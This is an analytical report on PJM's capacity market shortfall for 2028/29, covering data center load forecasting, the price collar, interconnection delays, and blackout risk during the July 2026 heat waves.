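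Utilities now have to report each customer or campus separately. In its template, PJM asks who owns the project, where it is, whether the developer controls the site and has permits, how far along it is, and what money the customer has committed. PJM can reject or discount a request if the utility leaves out this information. PJM keeps the details confidential and publishes only combined or anonymous figures.

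Utilities must also ask customers without a firm contract whether they have made the same request elsewhere, inside or outside PJM's region. If a developer is considering three sites for a 300-megawatt project, PJM would normally count 100 megawatts at each. It can give more weight to a site where the project has passed important milestones. If a utility reports a possible duplicate but can't give the number of sites or megawatts, PJM removes the whole request. These rules should catch duplicate requests from honest developers, but they depend on what customers choose to tell their utility.

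State regulators can comment on a utility's numbers before the utility submits them to PJM. If they don't respond, PJM treats that as a decision not to take part. The utility can submit its own figure even if the regulator disagrees. PJM discloses whether a review took place but not what the regulator thought.

As a fourth change, PJM hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates (2026) to forecast hourly data center demand from 2027 to 2047. The firm combines information about individual projects with a wider market analysis that includes limits on how fast the industry can grow, and it produces several scenarios to show the uncertainty.

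PJM compares each utility's total with the consultant's range. If the total is inside the range, PJM averages it with the other estimates. If it is above the range, PJM leaves it out of the average. If it is below, PJM proposes the consultant's figure, but the utility can keep its own lower one, so it is easier for a utility to keep its forecast low than to raise it.

PJM will also compare past adjustments with actual demand and publish the results every spring. Until now, there has been little public record for holding utilities accountable.

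PJM had expected the consultant's findings in October, but its *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page lists the firm's forecast review among the papers for meetings on 2 and 24 November. PJM also planned to settle its own adjustments in November, before the full forecast in January.

### How 6,831 megawatts could become 630

The 630 megawatts that Howland reported in November is the Jefferies analysts' estimate of the smallest possible purchase, not a PJM figure.

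It is possible to work out how much lower the forecast would have to be. PJM has already secured 149,182 accredited megawatts for 2028/29. A remaining gap of 630 implies a requirement of about 149,812, and dividing that by July's multiplier of 0.9401 gives the peak:

149,812 ÷ 0.9401 ≈ 159,360 megawatts

That is about 6,600 megawatts, or 4%, below the forecast PJM used in July. The table shows the gap under all three forecasts for 2028, with the multiplier and the purchased capacity unchanged.

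| Forecast for 2028 | Peak (megawatts) | Requirement (accredited megawatts) | Gap (accredited megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 170,370 | about 160,160 | about 10,980 |
| January 2026, used in July | 165,954 | 156,013 | 6,831 |
| Implied by the Jefferies estimate | about 159,360 | about 149,810 | 630 |

The reduction in the forecasts may be somewhat smaller. If the analysts subtracted new plants already under contract, as PJM proposed to do, those plants would account for part of the drop. PJM may also change the numbers the utilities submitted, although its new rules let a utility keep a low figure.

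Even so, the direction is clear, and PJM will probably have the new forecast before it buys anything. It had planned to take offers for the special purchase from 30 September to 21 October. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM postponed them after FERC approved only part of the plan. The purchase is now on hold until spring.

### Delayed, cancelled or better counted

A lower forecast for 2028 can mean that developers have postponed or cancelled projects, or that earlier forecasts included projects that were never likely to exist, such as those counted twice. Only the postponed data centers will need capacity in a later year.

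The January 2026 revision looks mostly like postponement. PJM cut its forecast for 2028 by 4,414 megawatts but its forecast for 2031 by only 1,630, and it raised its forecast for the mid-2030s. Jefferies read the revision the same way at the time. But some of the delay came from PJM's method rather than from developers. R Street explained that when a project shows no activity or financial commitment, PJM moves its assumed opening date beyond the three years that matter for capacity auctions. The developer may still intend to open on the original date, or may have no serious plan.

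It is less clear how much each cause contributed to the autumn revision. A delay of about a year would be enough to explain it, since the Jefferies estimate implies roughly the same peak for summer 2028 that PJM forecast in January for summer 2027, about 160,000 megawatts. Better counting probably also contributed, because September was the first time utilities had to ask customers about duplicates and report projects individually. The January 2027 forecast should help separate the two. If PJM lowers its forecast for 2028 but not for the 2030s, delays are the more likely explanation. A lasting drop would suggest cancellations and duplicates.

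PJM's January 2026 forecast has demand rising by another 5,963 megawatts in 2029/30, to 171,916. In August, PJM (2026) set the required reserve margin at 20.4% and the multiplier at 0.9232, which gives a requirement of 158,712 accredited megawatts. That is only 2,699 more than for 2028/29 because the multiplier fell. It fell because plants' ratings fell, so the same plants will also count for less toward the requirement. Under the new ratings, the 190,428 installed megawatts that PJM secured in July would be worth about 146,000 accredited megawatts, about 12,700 short of the requirement.

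A one-year delay would lower the 2029 peak to roughly PJM's 2028 figure of 165,954 megawatts. The requirement would then be about 153,200 megawatts, and the same plants would still fall about 7,200 short. New plants would reduce both gaps, and retirements would increase them. So even if the Jefferies estimate is right, the region may still not have enough capacity a year later.

### The dispute over the December auction

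PJM will hold the 2029/30 auction only weeks before it replaces the forecast the auction is based on. On 18 November, state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone the auction until data centers were removed from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the market monitor also supported a delay.

PJM's board refused on 25 November. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date two years earlier and that a last-minute change would disrupt the market, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). She said the price ceiling would protect customers and warned that leaving out data centers could mean buying too little capacity. The board also said that only FERC could postpone the auction and that dividing the costs among customers was mainly the states' job, according to Liu's *PJM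 capacity auction opens December 9* (2026).

Two days later, the advocates for Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania filed a complaint at FERC. They want PJM to take large data centers out of the forecast and buy capacity for them separately, at the data center companies' expense. They also want the current price limits, $181.91 to $337.83 per megawatt-day, to apply to the delayed auction. The market monitor estimates that using the current forecast will add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs.

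In its reply on 30 November, PJM called the proposal a "sweeping change" that FERC could not properly consider in under two weeks. It argued that every forecast is uncertain and that the advocates had not shown this one to be unusually unreliable.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with PJM's actions. PJM has rewritten its vetting rules and hired an outside forecaster to get better estimates of data center demand, and its previous revision cut the forecast for a single year by 4,414 megawatts. The advocates also have a point about time. The delivery year begins two and a half years from now, and PJM has held recent auctions much closer to the year they covered.

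But a delay just to update the forecast might save customers very little. With the July offers and the ordinary demand curve, the price would have stayed at the $325 ceiling until the forecast peak fell by roughly 9,000 megawatts. The Jefferies estimate implies a reduction of about 6,600 megawatts, so PJM would still have bought the same capacity at the same price. The demand curve for December is different, and sellers may offer more. Still, the example suggests why the advocates want data centers taken out altogether, which could be a much larger cut.

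The advocates argue that the ceiling limits the price per megawatt but not how many megawatts PJM buys. That is true, but it mattered little in July, when PJM bought almost all the capacity offered. The risk of buying too much is greater if the ceiling no longer limits the price or if suppliers offer much more capacity.

Leaving data centers out of the auction also carries the risk that Conboy described. Some have firm contracts and will open, and if PJM has not bought capacity for them by then, they will draw on reserves that other customers paid for. The advocates propose buying that capacity separately, but no such purchase is ready. Liu writes that PJM itself had planned to leave new data centers out of this auction but withdrew the plan after FERC rejected a related proposal in October.

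P3 (2026), a group that represents power producers, points out that if the auction goes ahead and demand turns out lower than forecast, PJM can correct part of the mistake in the top-up auctions. However, this helps only once PJM holds more than its requirement, and it doesn't change the price customers owe for the capacity PJM keeps. The advocates told FERC that court rulings make it difficult to rerun an auction or order refunds once the results are known.

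They asked FERC to decide by 8 December. FERC gave everyone until 17 December to respond, rejecting their request for a shorter period and PJM's for a longer one. Bidding runs from 9 to 15 December, so the auction will be over before responses are due unless FERC steps in early. PJM plans to publish the results on 22 December.

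## The price cap and the slow arrival of new power plants

Sellers received $325 per megawatt-day in July because a political settlement had capped the price at that level. PJM estimates that without the cap, the auction would have cost about $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 more megawatts from the same offers. The cap also applies to the auction that opens on 9 December, and PJM has not decided what will replace the cap.

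Critics say the price cap deters developers. It probably had little effect on supply for 2028/29, because a gas plant now takes about 44 months to develop and PJM held the July auction only 23 months before the delivery year. The cap could affect supply more in the 2030s.

### How the collar came about

The price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 at PJM's July 2024 auction. The region's surplus had nearly disappeared. According to PJM, sellers offered 1,020 accredited megawatts of generation and demand response beyond what it needed to buy, down from 8,530 in the previous auction.

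Pennsylvania and its governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint at FERC on 30 December 2024. The ordinary rules would have allowed a price of about $500 in the next auction. Pennsylvania argued that customers could pay up to $20.4 billion extra over two years without getting any additional capacity or reliability, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025). It said developers could not respond to high prices because PJM had a backlog of connection requests and was holding its auctions too close to the delivery year. The governors of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey supported the complaint.

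PJM and Shapiro announced a deal on 28 January 2025, Power Magazine reported. PJM would lower the price ceiling by about $175, to $325, and raise the floor from zero to $175. The floor was meant to give plant owners some certainty in exchange for the lower ceiling. The market monitor saw no economic basis for the floor and pointed out that $175 was well above the $116.30 average price in all auctions before 2025/26. FERC approved the deal 4-0 in April 2025.

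The Brattle Group, a consulting firm that PJM hired to test the collar, ran simulations in which the price fell to the floor about 46% of the time, but all three auctions since then have cleared at the ceiling. Brattle also estimated that supply would fall short on 0.06 days a year with the collar in place, well within the one-in-ten standard. However, two of the three auctions secured too little capacity to meet that standard.

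The original deal covered only two delivery years. By February 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states had endorsed an extension, and PJM's board decided on 12 February to seek one, according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026). Three days earlier, PJM had named the collar as one of five causes of its first shortfall.

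FERC approved the extension for 2028/29 and 2029/30 on 28 April 2026. According to the Troutman Energy Report, it accepted PJM's argument that the collar would limit price swings while PJM worked on broader reforms. PJM had promised to evaluate its investment incentives by the end of the year and to work out rules for 2030/31 onward. One commissioner who voted for the extension warned in a separate statement published by FERC that the extension would only make the situation more challenging without changes to PJM's market and to state permitting and procurement rules.

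### The simulation without the collar

PJM's simulation without the collar used the same offers as the July auction:

| | Actual auction | Simulation without the collar |
|---|---|---|
| Price in most of the region | $325.00 | $554.72 |
| Price in northern Illinois | $325.00 | $776.69 |
| Capacity bought (accredited megawatts) | 138,317.8 | 138,394.6 |
| Reserve margin, including self-supplying utilities | 14.7% | 14.8% |
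| Price × capacity bought | $16.4 billion | $29.7 billion |

Without the price cap, the total cost would have been 81% higher, but PJM would have bought only 0.06% more capacity because it had already bought nearly everything on offer. Supply would still have been far short of the requirement, so the $554.72 price is the maximum on the ordinary demand curve.

The price cap kept out more capacity in the previous auction, held in December 2025. Sellers offered about 810 accredited megawatts, about an eighth of that year's shortfall, at prices above the $333.44 cap.

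The simulation cannot show how sellers would have changed their offers, and it leaves out potential sellers who did not enter the auction. A developer who needs $500 to build a plant has little reason to enter an auction that pays at most $325, so such a developer does not appear in PJM's data.

Existing plants can also sell their capacity elsewhere. PJM wrote in its February report that neighboring regions had sometimes valued capacity above its own capped price, and that this had drawn some supply away. Exports and similar commitments rose from 1,426 installed megawatts for 2026/27 to 2,441 for 2027/28, then fell to 2,334 for 2028/29. PJM changed how it counts these commitments at the time of the increase, so the new method may account for part of it.

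### Would a higher price bring more plants?

The critics' main argument is that the cap is too low for new plants to cover their costs. LS Power, which builds and owns power plants, told FERC in 2025 that a new gas turbine opening in June 2028 would need about $513 per megawatt-day from the capacity market. After the July auction, Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325.

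PJM's demand curve is supposed to let plant owners recover the cost of a new plant over the long run, with low prices in years of surplus and high prices in years of shortage. But East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility, said that over the previous eight auctions, owners had received only 38% of what the reference plant needed. If PJM caps the price whenever capacity is scarce, owners can't earn enough in shortage years to make up for the low prices in surplus years.

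Some critics also expect the cap to make old plants close sooner. America's Power, a coal industry group, looked at a sample of plants that had received special payments to postpone retirement because the grid still needed them. It calculated that more than half could have covered their costs at a capacity price of $500, but none could at $325. If such plants announce they are closing, PJM may have to pay them separately to stay open, which would offset some of the savings from the cap.

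Hoos called the result an "intervention doom loop". Lower prices discourage investment, the shortage continues, and officials intervene again, as with PJM's plan to buy capacity under long-term contracts. Each intervention also gives investors another reason to expect the rules to change. PJM wrote in February that frequent revisions to its market had made developers hesitant to commit billions of dollars.

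The cap's defenders reply that the extra money would mostly go to existing plants. Pennsylvania's utility commission argued in 2025 that higher prices would overpay the owners of those plants as long as developers could not respond by building new ones. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, went further and said that no price could attract new plants until PJM fixed its connection process and returned to holding auctions three years ahead.

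The July figures support the defenders, at least for that auction. At a price of $554.72, the new and expanded plants would have received roughly $44 million of the additional $13.3 billion, or about a third of 1%. Constellation Energy, which sold 18,875 megawatts, mostly from plants that have run for years, would have been due at least $1.6 billion more. Constellation nevertheless supported the collar in 2025 as a stopgap, as did two other large plant owners, Calpine and Talen.

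A developer who started a gas plant right after the price jump of July 2024 and needed 44 months would finish around March 2028, just in time for the 2028/29 delivery year. The collar could have put off a few such projects, but only ones that had already secured a grid connection and turbines. A developer who started right after the July 2026 auction would finish around March 2030, three months before the first delivery year without the collar, so the rules after it expires matter far more to that developer than the $325 cap.

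Those rules are still unknown. Analysts at Jefferies told clients in July that they expected PJM to move to a system with "materially lower prices". If investors believe this, even removing the cap now might not persuade them to build. Greene and Willey of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026) that the underlying problem is that the market depends too much on short-term prices. PJM's board acknowledged in January that paying for capacity one year at a time may not be enough to get new plants built.

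### Why new plants are slow to arrive

PJM bought 525 accredited megawatts from new and expanded generators in July. At that rate, filling the gap would take 13 years, even if demand stopped growing and no plants closed.

About 85% of the much larger increase in gas came from higher accreditation ratings and coal plants switching fuel rather than new plants. PJM officials were more encouraged by the 270-megawatt gain in batteries and hybrid plants, which they called an early sign of "more to come", according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

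**Retirements.** Owners closed about 54 gigawatts of plants in PJM's region between 2011 and 2023, roughly the capacity of New York's entire grid. Many were coal plants that could not compete with cheap gas or would have needed expensive work to meet environmental rules. The closures caused few problems at the time because developers were building new gas plants and demand was flat. But they used up the surplus capacity shortly before forecasts of data center demand rose sharply. In PJM's auction data, generating capacity inside the region fell from 198,727 installed megawatts for 2021/22 to 186,134 for 2025/26, then rose to 193,379 for 2028/29.

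The auction delays that cut the lead time from three years to 23 months stem from a 2016 complaint by power producers, which eventually led FERC to order a pause in the auctions. In 23 months, a developer can finish a project that is already under way but can't build a large plant from scratch.

**Grid connections.** Before a plant can connect, PJM studies whether the network can carry its power and what upgrades that would require. It used to study requests one at a time. Most projects that could have opened by June 2027 had applied between 2015 and 2021, when prices were low and few people expected a shortage. PJM now studies requests in groups, and developers must put down money and prove they control the site. The first full group under the new rules, 617 projects totaling 169 gigawatts, entered study on 28 September, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of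 PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026). Gas accounts for 81 gigawatts and batteries for 50. PJM expects the studies to take one to two years.

So the cap has not stopped developers from applying. But an application costs far less than a power plant, and PJM warns that only some of these projects will operate.

PJM argues that its process for connecting new plants is no longer the main obstacle. It has signed connection agreements for 49 gigawatts of plants, but many are delayed and others are not being built. Since 2020, developers have also ended agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. PJM has an interest in this explanation, but power producers partly agree. Glen Thomas, who heads the producers' group P3, wrote in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (2026) that producers need transmission lines and contracts with data centers.

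Permitting problems caused 29% of the changes to construction milestones that PJM recorded between 2023 and 2025. Local opposition is a particular problem for renewable energy. PJM cites an estimate from Columbia University's Sabin Center that at least 30% of large US wind and solar projects are canceled during siting.

**Equipment and construction.** The wait for gas turbines and large transformers has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. This is the main reason the schedule for PJM's reference gas plant has stretched from 24 months to 44. Developers also pay interest for longer before they have anything to sell.

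A $2 billion gas plant planned by Advanced Power shows how these problems can combine. The plant had won a place in one of PJM's accelerated reviews, but the company asked to change the project because of turbine backlogs. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review* that PJM considered a waiver unfair to other developers. FERC agreed and refused the waiver in July.

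### Why customers offered less demand response

Companies offered 7,714 installed megawatts of demand response in July, down from 7,938 in December. Turbine shortages can't explain the drop, because a factory that agrees to cut its electricity use needs no new power plant and can often be ready within months.

The capacity price has risen elevenfold since the 2024/25 auction, while offers of demand response have fallen by 17%. A factory that could cut its demand by 10 megawatts would now bring in about $1.1 million a year, before the company that arranges the deal takes its share. PJM bought every megawatt of demand response offered, so neither the cap nor competition from power plants excluded any.

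PJM gives no reason for the latest fall. The requirement to be available in every hour of the year may have discouraged some customers, who could previously promise cuts for only certain hours. Clara Summers of the Citizens Utility Board told Utility Dive that "something isn't working" if such a cheap and quick resource shrinks while prices are high. In July, small generators and batteries on local networks could also compete for the first time, through companies that combine them into larger blocks, but nobody offered any.

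The fall in demand response weakens the argument that a higher price would have brought in more capacity quickly. If price were the main obstacle, demand response should have been among the first resources to grow.

### PJM's faster routes onto the grid

PJM has opened two fast tracks for large projects since 2025. Neither is likely to add much capacity before the 2028/29 delivery year.

The first is the Reliability Resource Initiative, a one-time selection of projects to join a group that PJM was already studying. In May 2025, PJM picked 51 projects totaling 11,793 megawatts, and 39 of these projects were upgrades to existing plants. Gas made up 69% of the capacity, and PJM expected 90% of the projects to be running by 2030. The projects should receive their connection agreements by January 2027. ESAI Power, a consulting firm, estimated that they would otherwise have waited until 2028 or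 later. PJM's February 2026 report mentions only 41 projects with 7,897 megawatts, which suggests some have dropped out.

FERC approved the second, the Expedited Interconnection Track, in June 2026. PJM can accept up to ten projects a year through it in 2026 and 2027. Each must provide at least 250 accredited megawatts, be able to open within three years, and have a commitment from a state authority to help speed up its permits. PJM aims to sign a connection agreement within ten months of the application.

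PJM announced the first three projects on 8 October, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026):

| Project | Developer | Location | Full output (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne, battery storage | Engie | Crawford, Pennsylvania | 860 |
| Galion, battery storage | Engie | Morrow, Ohio | 800 |
| Hunterstown, gas plant upgrade | LS Power | Adams, Pennsylvania | 455 |

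Together they total 2,115 megawatts at full output and at least 750 accredited megawatts. All three are due in mid-2029, just after the delivery year covered by the July auction. LS Power is going ahead with its upgrade even though it argued that $325 was too low, perhaps because expanding an existing plant is cheaper than building a new one.

Another option is to share an existing connection. For example, a battery at a solar farm could use the farm's connection at night, when it is idle. PJM's process for this has produced little so far. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway*, reported that MISO and SPP, the grid operators for much of the central United States, were studying about 15 and 14 gigawatts of such projects, respectively, mostly batteries. Observers said PJM's rules made combined projects difficult, and PJM was considering changes in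 August.

Under Fast Energization, its most ambitious proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. It filed the plan at FERC on 16 November, but the process would not start until late 2027, and the first projects would complete it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that putting everyone in one "mega queue" would slow down both power plants and their customers. Even if PJM keeps to its schedule, a developer who waits for the study before starting a 44-month gas project would not open the plant before late 2032.

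## What the shortfall means for the risk of blackouts

The shortfall makes it more likely that PJM will run out of power in 2028/29, though such blackouts would probably still be rare. If all 6,831 megawatts stayed missing, customers could expect to lose at least 2.3 times as much electricity in an average year as they would with full reserves. Most of this extra risk would disappear if the lower forecasts that utilities submitted this autumn turn out to be right.

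Descriptions of the danger vary widely. After the first shortfall, in December 2025, FERC commissioner Judy Chang spoke of a "grid reliability crisis", Utility Dive reported. After the July auction, Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, told clients that the gap was "manageable", according to Power Magazine.

### What a 14.7% reserve can cover

The 14.7% reserve for 2028/29 comes to about 24,470 installed megawatts above the forecast peak. During a heat wave on 2 July 2026, breakdowns took out 18,100 megawatts of generation, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), an account from the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst. The same breakdowns on the forecast peak day in 2028 would leave about 6,400 megawatts of that reserve. But roughly 7,700 megawatts of the full reserve is demand response, so PJM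 would need some customers to cut their use as agreed, though nobody else would lose power.

Demand should exceed the forecast peak in about half of all years. In its reserve study for 2027/28, PJM (2025) included a scenario with the weather of 21 July 2011, in which demand reaches 111% of the forecast peak. In 2028 that would be about 184,200 megawatts. If 18,100 megawatts of capacity also broke down, PJM would be nearly 12,000 megawatts short and would need imports or emergency measures. Even with a full 20% reserve, it would still be about 3,200 megawatts short.

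These sums are rough because solar panels produce less in the early evening than their installed capacity suggests, and some plants that sold no capacity will run anyway. When PJM calculated the reserve target in February, it assumed a fleet worth 154,234 accredited megawatts (*Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*, 2026). That was about 5,050 megawatts more than it later secured and only 1,416 short of the requirement at the time. Part of that 5,050-megawatt difference is probably planned projects that may never open and plants that sold their capacity to other regions, but the rest could still help. After the first shortfall, PJM (2025) pointed out that winter-only plants should be available in cold weather even if the auction could not buy their capacity, and that some owners might postpone retirements.

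### When shortages are most likely

PJM's simulations for 2028/29 indicate that if the region only just met the one-in-ten standard, most shortages would happen in winter, and these would be longer and deeper than those at other times of year.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a shortage | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Share of the electricity that customers would lose | 90.2% | 9.8% |
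| Average length of a day's shortage | about 4.4 hours | about 2.1 hours |
| Average size | about 6,100 megawatts | about 2,200 megawatts |

The last two rows come from dividing up PJM's totals for an average year, which are 0.348 hours of shortage and 1,793.5 megawatt-hours of lost electricity. Even the average winter shortage is less than 4% of demand on a very cold day, so most of the region would keep its power.

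PJM's demand is highest in summer, but its plants are much less reliable in extreme cold. The reserve study compares two bad days, one hot and one cold. On the hot day, 92% of conventional plant capacity is available at 6 p.m. On the cold day, demand is about 9,800 megawatts lower, but only 77% of that capacity is available at 7 a.m. Supply minus demand is therefore about 13,600 megawatts lower on the cold day, before PJM calls on batteries and demand response.

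Winter shortages also last longer because demand stays high overnight. If batteries run down on the first day of a cold spell, they may not be able to recharge before the second. In summer, most of the risk comes after 6 p.m., when solar output fades but air conditioners are still running.

The winter share of shortage days was higher in the study for 2027/28, at 75.6%. It fell partly because PJM's new forecast has less extreme winter demand. The summer risk is also rising because coal and gas plants that do well on summer evenings are retiring, while much of the new capacity is solar. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) projects that the winter share of shortage hours will rise again until 2032. After that, autumn becomes a growing concern because many plants close for maintenance then. Data centers add to the winter risk because their steady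 demand brings the winter peak closer to the summer one, as PJM's Stu Bresler explained after the auction.

### How much the risk increases

PJM's July press release gives no figure for the additional risk, but its simulations make it possible to calculate a minimum. At the one-in-ten standard, the region has 0.348 hours of shortage in an average year. If another 6,831 megawatts are missing in each of those hours, the expected loss of electricity is:

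1,793.5 + (6,831 × 0.348) ≈ 4,170 megawatt-hours a year

That is 2.3 times the level when the grid just meets the standard. The true figure would be higher, because the missing capacity would also cause shortages in hours that would otherwise have had none. The standard counts days with a shortage, and this calculation can't show how many more of those there would be.

Averaged over 67 million people, 4,170 megawatt-hours is about 62 watt-hours each, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for six hours. But most years would have no shortage, and in a bad year some people would lose heating or air conditioning for hours in dangerous weather.

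With a gap of 630 megawatts, the Jefferies analysts' low figure, the same calculation gives about 2,010 megawatt-hours, 12% more than at the standard.

### What PJM does before cutting off customers

PJM has a series of measures for days when power is scarce. The order can vary, but it is roughly this:

1. PJM issues a hot or cold weather alert and asks owners to postpone maintenance or bring plants and lines back early.
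2. It issues a maximum generation alert, which means that it expects to need every available plant. This corresponds to the first of three national alert levels. The alert also warns neighboring grids that PJM may cut its exports, as PA Environment Daily (2026) explained during a hot spell in May.
3. It calls on demand response. Customers have 30 minutes, one hour or two hours to cut their use, depending on their contract.
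4. At the second alert level, it calls on customers whose permits let them run their own generators only in an emergency. It can also ask the public to save electricity and prepare to lower the voltage slightly across the grid.
5. It stops exports and buys whatever it can from its neighbors.
6. At the third level, it may order utilities to cut off customers. Utilities normally rotate these outages among neighborhoods so that no one is without power for the whole emergency.

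The Department of Energy (DOE) can add two options under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order plants to run in an emergency. The secretary can allow plants to exceed the limits in their environmental permits, and can let PJM direct large loads to switch to their backup generators, which leaves more grid power for everyone else. PJM may use the second option only as a last resort before the third alert level, or during it. For an order on 30 June, PJM defined large loads as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

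### The heat waves of July 2026

PJM used most of these measures in July 2026, during two heat waves less than two weeks apart. The first was more serious.

On 2 July, temperatures reached 102°F in Baltimore and 101°F in Philadelphia and Washington. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) put peak demand at 168,158 megawatts, above the previous record of 165,563 from 2006. This figure includes demand that customers cut at PJM's request. The highest load the grid actually carried was 162,713 megawatts.

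PJM gave the first notice of demand response at 11:30 a.m., and some customers cut their use from 1:30 p.m. until 9:30 p.m. At 5 p.m. it called on the customers with emergency generators. By 5:36 p.m. the lines into Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's zone were under so much strain that PJM told every demand response customer there to cut back immediately. It also warned large loads in those areas that they might have to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. PJM did not order the switch, but DOE (2026) wrote that conditions had "nearly compelled" it to.

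Before the summer, PJM (2026) studied a peak of 169,128 megawatts, a level it expected demand to exceed only one year in ten, and reported "no reliability concerns". Actual demand stayed just below that level, but breakdowns took well over 12,800 megawatts of capacity offline, the amount PJM considers normal for the season.

The second heat wave began as PJM was preparing to publish the auction results. On 13 July, Bresler (2026) told the energy secretary in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* that PJM expected demand to peak at about 162,700 megawatts on 15 July and might not have enough reserves. Some plants had nearly used up the running hours their permits allowed. He asked for permission to exceed limits on pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and to use backup generators before cutting power to homes.

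DOE issued Order 202-26-35 the next day, 14 July. The order ran from 11:59 p.m. that night to 11:59 p.m. on 21 July, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). It covered 609 generating units with a combined output of about 25,300 megawatts, though PJM needed only a few of them to exceed their limits. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reported that 23 units at 20 plants ran beyond their permits for a total of 692 hours.

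| | 1–5 July | 14–17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (megawatts) | 168,158, including demand that customers cut | 159,021 |
| Highest level of plant outages (megawatts) | 18,100 | 17,707 |
| Highest national alert level | Second | First |
| Largest demand response call (megawatts) | about 6,113 | none listed |
| Plants running beyond permit limits (megawatts) | about 3,250 | about 5,470 |
| Trade with other grids | PJM cut exports and was a net importer for part of 3 and 4 July | PJM steadily exported about 6,000 megawatts to MISO |

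PJM was also lucky with the weather. Smoke from wildfires in Canada and Minnesota kept temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the forecast, which reduced demand for air conditioning. The smoke also cut solar output, but the 15 July peak was still about 3,700 megawatts lower than PJM had expected. No customers lost power because of a shortage during either heat wave.

The emergency order and the auction result happened to come out on the same day. The order dealt with hot weather in 2026/27, a year without a shortfall, so it is not evidence that the 6,831-megawatt gap had already caused trouble.

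However, July gives some idea of what a smaller reserve would mean. PJM's base auction for 2026/27 left a reserve of about 30,000 megawatts, equal to 18.9% of a forecast peak of about 159,000. The reserve for 2028/29 is about 24,500 megawatts. A day as extreme as 2 July would therefore start with roughly 5,500 fewer megawatts to spare in 2028/29, nearly as much as PJM got from demand response that day. PJM could still turn to backup generators and imports, but it would be much closer to cutting off customers. If the 2028 peak forecast drops to about 159,360 megawatts, as the Jefferies estimate implies, the reserve would rise to about 31,000.

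The regional reserve is also a poor guide to local problems. PJM's reserve study assumes that power can move freely within the region, but on 2 July the worst strain was around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. The same areas were also strained during a hot spell in May, when many plants were closed for maintenance. PJM (2026) wrote that losing one more large plant or line would have forced it to use backup generators there. The American Public Power Association reported that DOE issued another emergency order for PJM on 1 September.

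### Synapse's simulations of the years to 2030

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm, for an outside estimate of the number of shortage days. Synapse and two partners published *Assessing Electricity Resource Adequacy in Pennsylvania and PJM* in September 2026. They projected which plants would open and close under three scenarios, then simulated how often supply would fall short.

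| Scenario | Main assumptions | Shortage days a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No further data center growth | below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's January 2026 demand forecast and no new policies | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers and fewer new plants | 13.20 |

In both scenarios with new data centers, the region misses the one-in-ten standard every year from 2027 through 2030. In the reference scenario, it has 0.59 shortages a year by 2030, or about one every 20 months, which is nearly six times as many as the standard allows. Synapse attributes this mainly to a surge in data center demand that year, so 0.59 probably overstates the rate for 2028/29.

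The reference result is also probably too pessimistic for 2030. Synapse used the forecast that PJM is about to replace and assumed that PJM and the states would take no further action. But if data centers are only a year or two late, the same problem could appear in the early 2030s.

The figure of 13 days a year is much less useful as a prediction. In that scenario, data centers add more than 200 terawatt-hours of annual demand between 2029 and 2030 alone, while all of Pennsylvania used about 150 in 2025. That increase averages about 23,000 megawatts, whereas PJM estimated in November 2025 that demand would grow by up to about 30,000 megawatts over five years. By the 2030s, power plants in the scenario fall 2% to 19% short of the region's electricity demand. Utilities would almost certainly refuse or delay new connections long before that point.

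The comparison between scenarios is more reliable than any individual number. The region meets its standard when Synapse excludes new data centers but misses it when Synapse includes them, even under the middle forecast.

### The claim that PJM underestimates its plants

SemiAnalysis, which sells access to its rebuilt version of PJM's reserve study, argues that the region has more usable capacity than PJM thinks. Boswall and colleagues put the difference at 3,800 megawatts, or 56% of the July shortfall. They say that PJM makes two mistakes about winter:

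- Gas turbines can produce more power in cold air, which is denser, and PJM does not give them enough credit for this.
- Plants have become less likely to fail in the cold since Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, because federal rules have required owners to protect them better. PJM still relies heavily on older breakdowns.

PJM's own study gives some support to the second point. To simulate the coldest days, PJM picks at random from the plant records of seven real days, all between 2014 and 2019. On six of them, between 89% and 97% of conventional capacity was available at 7 a.m. On the seventh, 7 January 2014, it was 77%. Each extremely cold day in the model therefore has a one in seven chance of using the breakdowns from that one day, more than a decade ago.

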